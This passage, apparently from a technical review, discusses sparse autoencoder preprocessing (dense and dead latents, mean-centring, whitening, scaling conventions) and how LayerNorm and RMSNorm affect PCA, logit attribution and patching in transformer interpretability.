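In their main test, they found the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed it from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. They concluded that dense latents reflect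 a property of the residual stream.

This rules out dense latents being only noise from training. But it can't separate concepts from generic properties of the data, because the latents that reconstruct PC1 would pass the same test. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from GPT-2's activations, the median number of partly aligned latents fell from 65 to zero. Those latents had covered a real direction, even though the individual latents were arbitrary.

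The results also depend on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues consistently found one pair of opposite latents that reconstructs most of PC1, and the pair remained when they changed the sparsity or the dictionary size. Delisle and Tan also found two latents along PC1 in that model, where important latents are reproducible anyway. In Qwen and most of the Pythia models, the latents that reconstruct PC1 are much less orderly. The retraining test also used Gemma's last layer, where massive activations have probably mostly disappeared.

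There is better evidence that other dense latents represent something. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. One pair in the last layer tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, and deleting the pair reduces that uncertainty. About a fifth of the dense latents in that layer raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. These signals are relevant at nearly every token, so there is no reason to expect them to be sparse.

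The pair along PC1 fits none of these classes, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues couldn't readily interpret it. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they caution that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the network's own directions.

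## Offset and scaling choices before training a dictionary

Massive activations occur at a few tokens. Some networks also have dimensions that are large at every token and barely change between tokens, so all their activations share a large constant offset. PCA on centred data ignores this offset, but in an SAE it can stop most latents from ever firing. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on several networks. Almost none of the latents were dead (inactive on every input) with GPT-2, but 72% were with AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

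Subtracting the average activation before training usually solves this problem. People also rescale or whiten the activations, and published dictionaries follow different conventions.

### Constant shift and varying signal

To decide whether latent $i$ fires, an SAE takes the inner product of the activation $h$ with an encoder direction $w_i$. The biases usually start at zero, so before training this inner product is the latent's whole pre-activation, the value that goes into ReLU or TopK. If $\mu$ is the dataset's average activation, then

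$$w_i^\top h = w_i^\top \mu + w_i^\top (h - \mu)$$

The first term is a constant shift, and the second is a signal that varies with the input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and $w_i$ has length one. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets +10 from it on every input, while the other dimensions together typically add or subtract about 1, so the latent always fires. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 instead and never fires.

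Simon and colleagues compare the two terms with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of each dimension's standard deviation. With 1,000 dimensions, the example above has a $\gamma$ of about 32.

The share of dead latents follows from $\gamma$ because the encoder directions start out random. In $d$ dimensions, the inner product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector $v$ is roughly normal, with standard deviation $\|v\|/\sqrt{d}$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ across latents, the signals have one of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$, and $d$ cancels from their ratio. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A latent whose shift is further below zero than that never fires:

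$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With TopK, a latent also has to be among the $k$ largest of $n$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts mostly determine the order, so the bar is the shift that only a share $k/n$ of latents exceed. This is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above zero, and

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

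The second figure includes the latents that ReLU has already switched off. With 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26, and with 64 active latents out of 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42:

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The 3% figure at $\gamma = 1$ is too low. The TopK formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, because at lower values the signals also raise the TopK threshold. For any one input, the pre-activations of all the latents have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + \|\sigma\|^2}/\sqrt{d}$. Calculating the threshold from this standard deviation gives about 20% at $\gamma = 1$ and changes the other TopK figures by less than one percentage point.

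### Predicted and measured death rates

Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the share of dead latents before training in 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Neighbouring layers of one model tend to be similar, so the 454 layers amount to far fewer independent tests. But the formulas have no fitted constants, and the ReLU formula closely matched the results on synthetic data. Changing $\mu$ or $\sigma$ separately gave the same curves, as expected if only their ratio matters.

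The ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents when activations have heavy tails. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to activate some latents that the formula counts as dead.

Simon and colleagues scaled every activation to a fixed length before computing $\gamma$. An activation's length doesn't affect which latents TopK picks, but a few very long activations inflate $\sigma$. Without this scaling, the correlation between $\gamma$ and latent death in the image model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, the opposite of the predicted direction.

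### Why training is slow to revive them

An SAE's bias can learn the offset during training, but this may take too long to revive most dead latents. In synthetic data, latents that had positive pre-activations but never reached the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant latents shrank. Latents with negative pre-activations get no gradient and can revive only when the bias moves. When $\gamma$ was 5 or less, the bias learned 99% of the mean in about 200,000 steps. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, it had learned only 50–70% after two million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

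The bias learns slowly because the gradient for an encoder weight grows with the size of the input, but the bias gradient does not. Latents aligned with the mean learn to reconstruct it first, which removes most of the error that would have trained the bias. Until the bias learns the mean, part of the dictionary consists of latents that fire on every input and together reproduce a constant. An analyst could easily name such a latent after whatever the texts have in common, so it is worth checking its alignment with $\mu$ before interpreting it.

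The mean's absolute length also matters. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's mean was 160 times longer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

### Mean-centring

Subtracting $\mu$, or starting the bias at $\mu$, removes the shift. Before training, this cut the share of dead latents from 83% to near zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. Without centring, about 75% of latents in a middle layer of ESM3 were dead at the end of training. An auxiliary loss designed to revive dead latents reduced this to about 25%, while centring kept it near zero throughout training. Centring made little difference in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which have a low $\gamma$.

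Centring also improved the features the dictionaries found. In synthetic data, it raised the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its best-matching latent from 0.38 to 0.97. In ESM3, an uncentred dictionary with 8,192 latents captured 73 of 187 known biological concepts. A centred dictionary of the same size captured 127, and one with only 2,048 latents captured 100.

Simon and colleagues also conclude that the surviving latents are more monosemantic, meaning that each one's strongest inputs resemble each other more. This is less clear for ESM3, where centring produced more high-scoring latents, but they made up a smaller share of the live ones. The centred dictionary had twice as many latents with a score above 0.5, but it also had roughly 5,000 with a nonzero score, while the uncentred one had only about 1,400 live latents.

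The mean can be a bad choice of centre. In four of the 19 models, a few extremely long activations pulled it far from the typical activation. In one layer of DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead before training without centring, 92% were dead after subtracting the mean, and none were dead after subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations. Extreme tokens move this median much less than the mean, which minimises total squared distance instead.

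Counting dead latents can also miss a failure. Centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents in AlphaFold3 or the DNA model Evo1, but more than 640 latents fired at a time, against a target of 64.

The offset is a real property of these networks, and Simon and colleagues cite work suggesting that such dimensions help stabilise training. But the offset is the same for every input, so it can't distinguish one concept from another, and storing it in the bias loses no information.

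### Layers that need whitening

Centring does not always prevent dead latents. In Evo1, it reduced their share before training from 96% to 73%, and 58% were dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those four directions have much larger signals than the rest and fill nearly all the places in the top $k$. The first layers of four other models had the same problem in a milder form, with 21–26% of latents dead after centring.

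Whitening brought the share of dead latents to zero in every layer tested. Standardising each dimension of Evo1's activations reduced it only to 49%, because standardising leaves the correlations between dimensions in place. Partial whitening, in which Simon and colleagues replaced each variance $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$, also eliminated dead latents at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6. At that setting, a direction that originally had 10,000 times another's variance still has about 40 times as much.

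To predict which layers need whitening, they suggest the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variance. If $p_j$ is component $j$'s share of the variance, it is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\right)$$

They recommend whitening when this is below about 2% of the number of dimensions, but their results don't follow the rule very closely. After centring, a DINOv2-L layer at 1.3% had only 2% dead latents, while an ESM3 layer at 1.4% had 21%.

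### What published dictionaries keep and discard

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) divides all activations from a layer by one number, so that their average squared length is 1. *Llama Scope* (2024) also uses fixed scale factors. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) subtracts the mean of each activation's entries, then scales the activation to length 1. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trains one SAE on activations from several layers. It subtracts the mean of each activation's entries, then divides by their standard deviation. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) leaves out activations of extreme length, which are most common at first tokens in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

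| Convention | Kept | Lost | Gains weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor for all activations (Gemma Scope, Llama Scope) | Directions, relative lengths, offset | Original units | Nothing |
| Each activation scaled to a fixed length (OpenAI, ScopeSAE) | Direction of each activation, most of the offset | Length | Short activations |
| Extreme activations left out (Qwen-Scope) | Lengths and offset of ordinary activations | Extreme tokens | Ordinary tokens, directions outside PC1 |

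Accounts of Anthropic's convention differ. Lieberum and colleagues describe scaling the whole dataset by one factor, chosen to make the average length $\sqrt{d}$, whereas Simon and colleagues describe rescaling every token to that length. Only the second method discards differences in length between tokens.

Multiplying every activation by a single factor $c$ is the most conservative choice. It multiplies the squared error by $c^2$, which has the same effect as dividing a penalty on the number of active latents by $c^2$. With an L1 penalty, the latents also scale by $c$, so the effective penalty is divided by only $c$. With TopK, the best dictionary is the same at any scale. Lieberum and colleagues rescale because the lengths of raw activations differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and a common scale lets them use the same training settings for every layer. They then fold the factor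 into the SAE's weights so that it works on the original activations.

Scaling the activations by a global factor leaves $\gamma$ unchanged, and the biases in *Gemma Scope* start at zero, so training has to learn any offset. Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried, but they didn't test a Gemma model.

Unlike mean-centring, OpenAI's subtraction removes only the part of an activation along the direction in which all entries are equal. If one of GPT-2's 768 dimensions has an offset of 1,000, this subtracts about 1.3 from every entry and removes only 1/768 of the offset's squared length, so the offset remains almost as large as before.

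Scaling each activation to a fixed length gives every token about the same say in training. Without it, an error that is 10% of an activation's length counts 2,500 times as much at a token with an activation 50 times as long. But this scaling can also bend straight lines. Suppose an activation is $b + ac$, where $b$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $a$ is the strength of a concept. After scaling to length one, it becomes

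$$\frac{b + ac}{\sqrt{1 + a^2}}$$

As $a$ goes from 1 to 2 to 4, the coordinate along $c$ rises from 0.71 to 0.89 to 0.97, while the coordinate along $b$ falls from 0.71 to 0.45 to 0.24. A latent for $b$ would therefore seem to weaken as $a$ grows, even though the amount of $b$ in the original activation stays the same. The scaling also bends the straight line into an arc, which an SAE may then cover with several latents, each responding to part of it. The best argument for this convention is that the network's own normalisation layers do something very similar before later layers use the activations.

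*ScopeSAE* stores each activation's average and standard deviation, so its output can be restored to the original length, but no latent represents that length. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), the encoder scores latents by a mixture of inner product and cosine similarity, and the decoder must reconstruct activations at full length. Training collapsed when the encoder used only cosine similarity, because the latents had no information about length. OpenAI's SAEs avoid this collapse by scaling the target as well. *Size Doesn't Matter* suggests that latents for position may need length more than latents for meaning do, in which case no single scaling convention suits all latents.

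### Whitening: better probes, worse reconstruction

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They centred the activations, rotated them onto their principal components and divided each coordinate by $\sqrt{\lambda_j + \varepsilon}$, where $\lambda_j$ is its variance and $\varepsilon$ a small constant. The settings they list make 12 matched pairs of ReLU SAEs and eight pairs of TopK SAEs. The average scores were:

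| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Next-token predictions preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Accuracy of probes using one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Selectivity of deleting a concept's latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

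Whitening raised probing accuracy by about five percentage points for both types of SAE. The other two interpretability measures showed statistically significant improvements only for ReLU SAEs. The paper reports a 372% increase in selectivity for ReLU SAEs, but from a very low starting point. Whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below ordinary TopK SAEs on those two measures, though the two types also differed in sparsity.

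There is a classical reason to expect better directions after whitening. Suppose $h = As$, where the columns of $A$ are the true concept directions and the entries of $s$ are independent with variance 1. The covariance is then $AA^\top$, and a whitening matrix $W$ satisfies

$$(WA)(WA)^\top = I$$

If there are as many concepts as dimensions, the directions in $WA$ are perpendicular, so finding them only requires finding the right rotation. Sarawatula and Klindt simulated this with two concepts in two dimensions. After whitening, but not before, the sparsest solution was also the one closest to the true directions. But people use SAEs because they expect more concepts than dimensions. $WA$ then has more columns than rows, so its columns can't all be perpendicular, and the argument no longer applies.

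In whitened coordinates, every direction also has equal weight in the reconstruction error. This helps when a high-variance direction such as PC1 would otherwise dominate the error and a low-variance direction carries a rare concept. If the low-variance direction is noise, however, the SAE uses latents to reconstruct noise. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that this may explain the worse reconstruction. The constant $\varepsilon$ limits the effect because a direction has variance $\lambda_j/(\lambda_j + \varepsilon)$ after whitening, which is still small when $\lambda_j$ is well below $\varepsilon$.

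The paper is inconsistent on this point, however. It describes mapping the SAE's output back to the original coordinates before computing the reconstruction loss. Large-variance directions would then still dominate the error, and whitening would change only the encoder's input and the penalty on the latents. Yet the paper explains the worse reconstruction by assuming that all directions count equally. Simon and colleagues also attribute the gains to equal weighting.

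If the weights are equal, explained variance must drop somewhat, because the score still weights directions by their original variance. The lower score for next-token predictions is harder to dismiss, because it measures what the network does with the reconstruction. The trade may be worth it for finding latents to inspect, but probably isn't for putting reconstructions back into a running model, at least in these two models.

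### Whether the latents themselves change

Preprocessing clearly changes how many latents are dead and how well the latents score, but it is much less certain whether the same latents reappear under a different convention. Sarawatula and Klindt compared average scores, and Simon and colleagues counted dead latents and captured concepts, but neither paper matches latents across dictionaries. Comparing published dictionaries can't answer the question either, because Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope cover different models.

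The closest evidence concerns reproducibility between runs with the same preprocessing. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. When they removed PC1 from both inputs, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred between runs rose from 3–4% to 83–93%. Normalising each input gave no comparable gain. So the two treatments aren't interchangeable, though both reduce the influence of extreme activations.

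Comparing conventions also requires a baseline, because latents change from run to run even when the convention stays the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their random starting points on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents appeared in almost every run, while a smaller group almost never recurred. The baseline also depends on the setup. Delisle and Tan's smaller GPT-2 dictionaries shared only 47% of their latents.

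Both teams match latents by cosine similarity, which whitening changes. For example, two latents with directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ in whitened coordinates are perpendicular. If the first axis originally had ten times the standard deviation of the second, their directions in the original coordinates are $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The pair would therefore count as a match in the original coordinates but not in the whitened ones.

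A fair test would train several SAEs per convention on the same activations, convert all their directions to one set of coordinates, and compare how well latents match between conventions with how well they match within each. It should also compare the subspaces that groups of latents span, since these can recur when the individual latents don't. Replacing unstable latents would matter less than losing stable ones, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting the unstable ones had little effect on reconstruction or the model's predictions.

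## Normalisation layers inside the network

In most transformers, normalisation layers rescale only the copy of the residual stream that each attention layer or MLP takes as input. The stream itself keeps its original scale, so PCA or an SAE fitted to it decomposes vectors that differ from the ones those layers receive.

### From activations to an ellipsoid

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, while Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm. For an activation $h$ with $d$ entries, the two operations are

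$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - m\mathbf{1}}{s} + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{r}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation's entries, $r$ is their root mean square, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In practice, $s$ and $r$ include a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The network computes $m$, $s$ and $r$ separately for each token but uses the same learned gains $\gamma$ and biases $\beta$ for all tokens.

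*Re-Introducing LayerNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) breaks what LayerNorm does before applying its gains into three steps. LayerNorm removes the activation's component along the uniform vector $\mathbf{1}$, scales the rest to length one, and multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$. For example, $(5, 2, -1)$ has a mean of 2, so the first step gives $(3, 0, -3)$. The other two give about $(1.22, 0, -1.22)$, which has length $\sqrt{3}$. RMSNorm skips the first step.

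Before the gains are applied, every output therefore lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. With LayerNorm, the sphere has one dimension fewer because every output is perpendicular to the uniform vector. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves for both operations that the gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. LayerNorm's biases shift this ellipsoid. The gains can't restore the original lengths, which vary from token to token, because every token gets the same gains.

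Subtracting the mean seems to matter little for performance, although it has an exact effect on PCA. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed leaving it out and found that models did as well or better. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli found that activations in models trained with RMSNorm are nearly perpendicular to the uniform vector anyway, so the subtraction would remove very little. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that RMSNorm has since become the standard.

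### A component fixed by the gains

Let $y_i$ be the entries of a LayerNorm output before the gains, so that $z_i = \gamma_i y_i + \beta_i$ are the final entries. The $y_i$ sum to zero for every token. If no gain is zero, then

$$\sum_i \frac{z_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i y_i + \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every token, so the outputs have zero variance along the direction $(1/\gamma_1, \dots, 1/\gamma_d)$. PCA must return a component with no variance, and we can calculate its direction from the gains without running the network.

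Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, checked this on nine LayerNorm models with random initial weights, and the predicted and measured directions had a cosine of at least 0.9999. This is a weak test, because gains normally start at 1, which makes the predicted direction the uniform vector. Three image models with unequal gains give a better test. Their predicted directions had cosines of only 0.56, 0.045 and 0.007 with the uniform vector, and the measured directions still matched the predictions to at least three decimal places. Because the result is a theorem, a mismatch means that something went wrong in the measurement, so Shirodkar and Narayanan suggest using it to check recordings.

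Unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm doesn't remove the variance along any direction. If its inputs are standard normal, the outputs before the gains vary equally in every direction. The gains then give dimension $i$ a nonzero variance of $\gamma_i^2$. In five RMSNorm models, the cosine with the direction predicted for LayerNorm was at most 0.10. These models may still have directions with almost no variance, but the data or the training must have produced them.

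Shirodkar and Narayanan also report that training produces directions with about a thousand times less variance than the predicted one. This is impossible, because the predicted direction has no variance. The difference probably comes from an offset, because the matrix they define for this comparison averages products of activations without subtracting the mean. Its value along the predicted direction is therefore the square of a constant that depends on the biases. In one layer of the smallest Pythia model, that value was 2.40, compared with 0.002 along the direction with the lowest value. Leaving out centring inflated the second axis of the parabola in the same way.

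The zero-variance component also makes whitening unreliable, because the result along that direction depends entirely on rounding error and any small constant the analyst added to the variance.

### How one direction changes the reading of another

Suppose an activation has 3 units along a direction $A$ and none along a perpendicular direction $B$. Scaled to length one, it has a reading of 1 along $A$. Adding 4 units along $B$ makes the vector 5 units long, so the reading along $A$ falls to 3/5, although the amount of $A$ hasn't changed:

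| Units along $A$ | Units along $B$ | Length | $A$ after scaling | $B$ after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 12 | 12.4 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

RMSNorm scales to length $\sqrt{d}$ instead of 1, which multiplies all the readings by $\sqrt{d}$. In general, if an added perpendicular component makes up a share $q$ of the new squared length, every other reading is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-q}$. With 4 units along $B$, $q$ is 16/25 and the factor is 0.6.

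Scaling can therefore make independent variables dependent. Suppose four equally common activations cover every combination of 1 or 3 units along $A$ and 0 or 4 units along $B$. The two amounts are independent, and PCA finds both directions exactly, with 80% of the variance along $B$ and 20% along $A$. After each activation is scaled to length one, the amounts along $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of −0.96, and PC1 has 98% of the variance and points along roughly $0.82B - 0.57A$. Someone who saw only the scaled data would probably report a single factor with $A$ at one end and $B$ at the other.

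This example exaggerates the effect in a real network, where an activation is the sum of many components. If all four activations also have 20 units along a third direction, the length barely changes with $A$ or $B$, and the correlation between the two readings shrinks to −0.02. The coupling is strong only when one component supplies a large share of the vector's length, as massive activations do.

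For some data, normalisation does not change the principal components. *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix* (2018) considers elliptical distributions centred at the origin, such as Gaussians, whose points form a stretched round cloud. Scaling these points to length one keeps the principal components and their order. *On the eigenvalues of the spatial sign covariance matrix* (2015) shows that the variances move closer together. In two dimensions, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, PC1's share of the variance falls from 90% to 75%.

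Real activations often have a constant offset and a few extreme values, so they don't meet these conditions. The learned gains can also reorder the components by stretching some dimensions more than others, as standardising did with the parabola. PCA can therefore find different components before and after a normalisation layer, and both results can be correct. The residual stream is better for studying what each layer adds, and the normalised vectors are better for studying what the next layer receives.

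### Freezing the scale

If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the outputs that add up to the residual stream, then after RMSNorm the next layer receives

$$\gamma \odot \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots}{r(h)}$$

Each term in this sum depends on all the others through $r(h)$, which also tends to grow with depth as layers keep adding to the stream. An output of 3 units makes up 0.3 of a stream of length 10 but only 0.1 of one of length 30, so later layers receive a smaller component along the same direction even if nothing removes it.

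Researchers usually deal with this by freezing the scale, which means recording $r(h)$, or $s$ for LayerNorm, during a normal run and treating it as a constant when splitting the result among components. Direct logit attribution uses the frozen scale to estimate how much each component contributes to the logits, the scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities. It divides a component's output by the frozen scale and multiplies the result by the gains and the output weights. The exact alternative is to subtract the component from the final activation, normalise again and measure how the logits change.

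In the example with 3 units along $A$ and 4 along $B$, suppose a logit equals the reading along $A$, which is 0.6. With the scale frozen, $A$ contributes 0.6 and $B$ contributes 0, so the contributions sum to the logit. Deleting $A$ also lowers the logit by 0.6, but deleting $B$ raises it by 0.4, so the effects measured by deletion sum to only 0.2. Freezing the scale makes the contributions add up, but it omits each component's effect on the logit through the vector's length.

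Normalisation matters more in some cases than in others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which are attention heads that take over when the heads that normally supply a name are deleted. Deleting heads also changes the normalisation, which could by itself make the remaining heads look more active. But when every LayerNorm scale was frozen at its value in the intact model, the known backup heads still showed 81% of their increase, so rescaling did not cause most of it. Freezing the scales also made backup heads easier to distinguish from other heads, raising the probability that the method ranked a backup above a non-backup from 0.94 to 0.98.

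*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that freezing the normalisation scale had opposite effects in two models. The researchers set four selected dimensions to zero at the inputs to certain attention layers. This cut the smaller model's average score on four tasks from 29% to 4.5%, but only to 15% when the scale was frozen, so rescaling caused part of the damage. The larger model scored 29% after an ordinary deletion and 22% with the scale frozen, so rescaling helped it.

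Some disagreements between attribution methods have causes other than normalisation. In *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026), one component of a Qwen model and one of a Llama model each changed sign depending on whether the researchers divided up a fixed output or measured how a change passed through the network. But freezing the final normalisation scale did not change the sign of the paper's main effect in either model.

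### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Removing normalisation is a more direct way to find out what it does to these methods. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each token's standard deviation $s$ with one fixed number, the average over many tokens. This turns the layer into a linear map plus a constant, and both can be merged into the next layer's weights.

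Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the models beyond repair. The researchers therefore replaced them one at a time and trained the model after each replacement. They started with the LayerNorms at the inputs to the MLPs, then replaced those in the attention layers, and ended with the final LayerNorm. They also added a penalty that encouraged similar standard deviations at all token positions. The process took 300 to 800 training steps, depending on the model.

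Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, used a gentler method, in which all the chosen layers fade gradually from LayerNorm to a linear map at the same time. They tried it with and without keeping the final LayerNorm. The losses on held-out web text, in nats per token, were:

| Model | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | All removed, one at a time (Baroni and colleagues) | All but the last faded out (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All faded out (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
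|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm increases the loss only slightly, by at most 0.07 nats, although Baroni and colleagues found that longer training didn't eliminate the increase. On a broader collection of texts, however, their GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median loss was 1.09 instead of 1.01, so a tiny number of texts caused almost all of the difference in the average. The gradual method avoided this problem, with losses of 2.53 and 2.65 on the same collection.

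*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also removed LayerNorm, from a model of GPT-2's size with a different attention function, and the loss rose by only 0.009. So models of this size can do without LayerNorm once trained, though nobody has shown the same for today's much larger models.

### What became exact

Direct logit attribution benefited most from removing LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates with the exact effect of deleting each attention head's output in GPT-2 Small. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model (confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% after ordinary fine-tuning, and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

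The zero follows from algebra, because the final LayerNorm is the only nonlinear step on the direct path from a component to the logits, and the estimate must be exact once that step is linear. The 49% is the informative number, since it shows how far the frozen-scale estimates can be from the effect of a deletion. Some of that gap exists because the estimate and the deletion measure different things, as with the −0.4 for $B$, and does not mean that the frozen-scale numbers were miscalculated.

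### Neurons that work through length

Freezing the LayerNorm scale hides how some of GPT-2's neurons work. These "confidence neurons" are in the last MLP and have large output weights that affect all the logits almost equally. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so these neurons seem to do nothing when the scale is frozen. But they make the final activation longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number. This shrinks the differences between the logits and makes the model less certain.

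The neuron acts like the 4 units along $B$. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 2, the model gives the leading one a probability of 88%. Multiplying the difference by 0.6 lowers this to 77% without changing which token leads.

Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in all versions of GPT-2 Medium. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, which removes its context-specific contribution. This raised the loss in the original model, raised it less in the version with ordinary fine-tuning, and did not change it in the version without LayerNorm. The result is strong evidence that these neurons work through normalisation.

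The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose to 0.034. (The paper gives the original gap as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests it should be 0.019.) The researchers doubt that three silent neurons explain all of the overconfidence.

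Kanavalau and colleagues offer another possible cause. With a final normalisation layer, multiplying the last activation by a positive number doesn't change the logits, so training can't reduce the loss by making activations longer. Without one, longer activations increase the differences between logits, which reduces the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. When they trained small models without a final normalisation layer or any other control on length, the logits grew rapidly.

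### What did not improve

Attribution patching gave disappointing results. Researchers often test a component by activation patching, copying its activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Attribution patching estimates the effect without making each copy, by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

It was reasonable to blame LayerNorm for errors in this estimate. Suppose the current activation is 3 units along $A$, and the patch would add 4 along $B$. The normalised reading along $A$ is at its maximum of 1, so its gradient is zero in every direction. The estimated change is therefore zero, but the real change is −0.4. Neel Nanda, who proposed the method, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this kind of reason.

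Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate, using 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They patched the residual stream, where the method was known to do badly. Without LayerNorm, the error averaged over layers was slightly larger, by 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The remaining possible causes are the other nonlinear steps between the patched activation and the output, which are the softmax in attention and the activation functions in the MLPs.

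The example with $A$ and $B$ shows that LayerNorm can ruin an estimate, but it was not the main problem in the case that Baroni and colleagues measured. Normalisation is therefore not to blame for every failure of a linear method. Their result covers only one task in the smallest model, so LayerNorm may still cause errors elsewhere.

The experiments also didn't cover PCA or SAEs, so we can't tell from them which components in GPT-2 exist because of normalisation. It would be fairly easy to test this with the released models by fitting the same decomposition to the versions fine-tuned with and without LayerNorm and seeing which components disappear. A dominant PC1 would be a good candidate to disappear, since the first token's activation in GPT-2 Medium had a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm and 300 to 500 without.

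Another option is to train without normalisation from the start, which is common in interpretability research on very small models. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compared models trained this way with models trained with RMSNorm. The same patterns appeared in both, but the differences between architectures were smaller with RMSNorm.

### Direction without length

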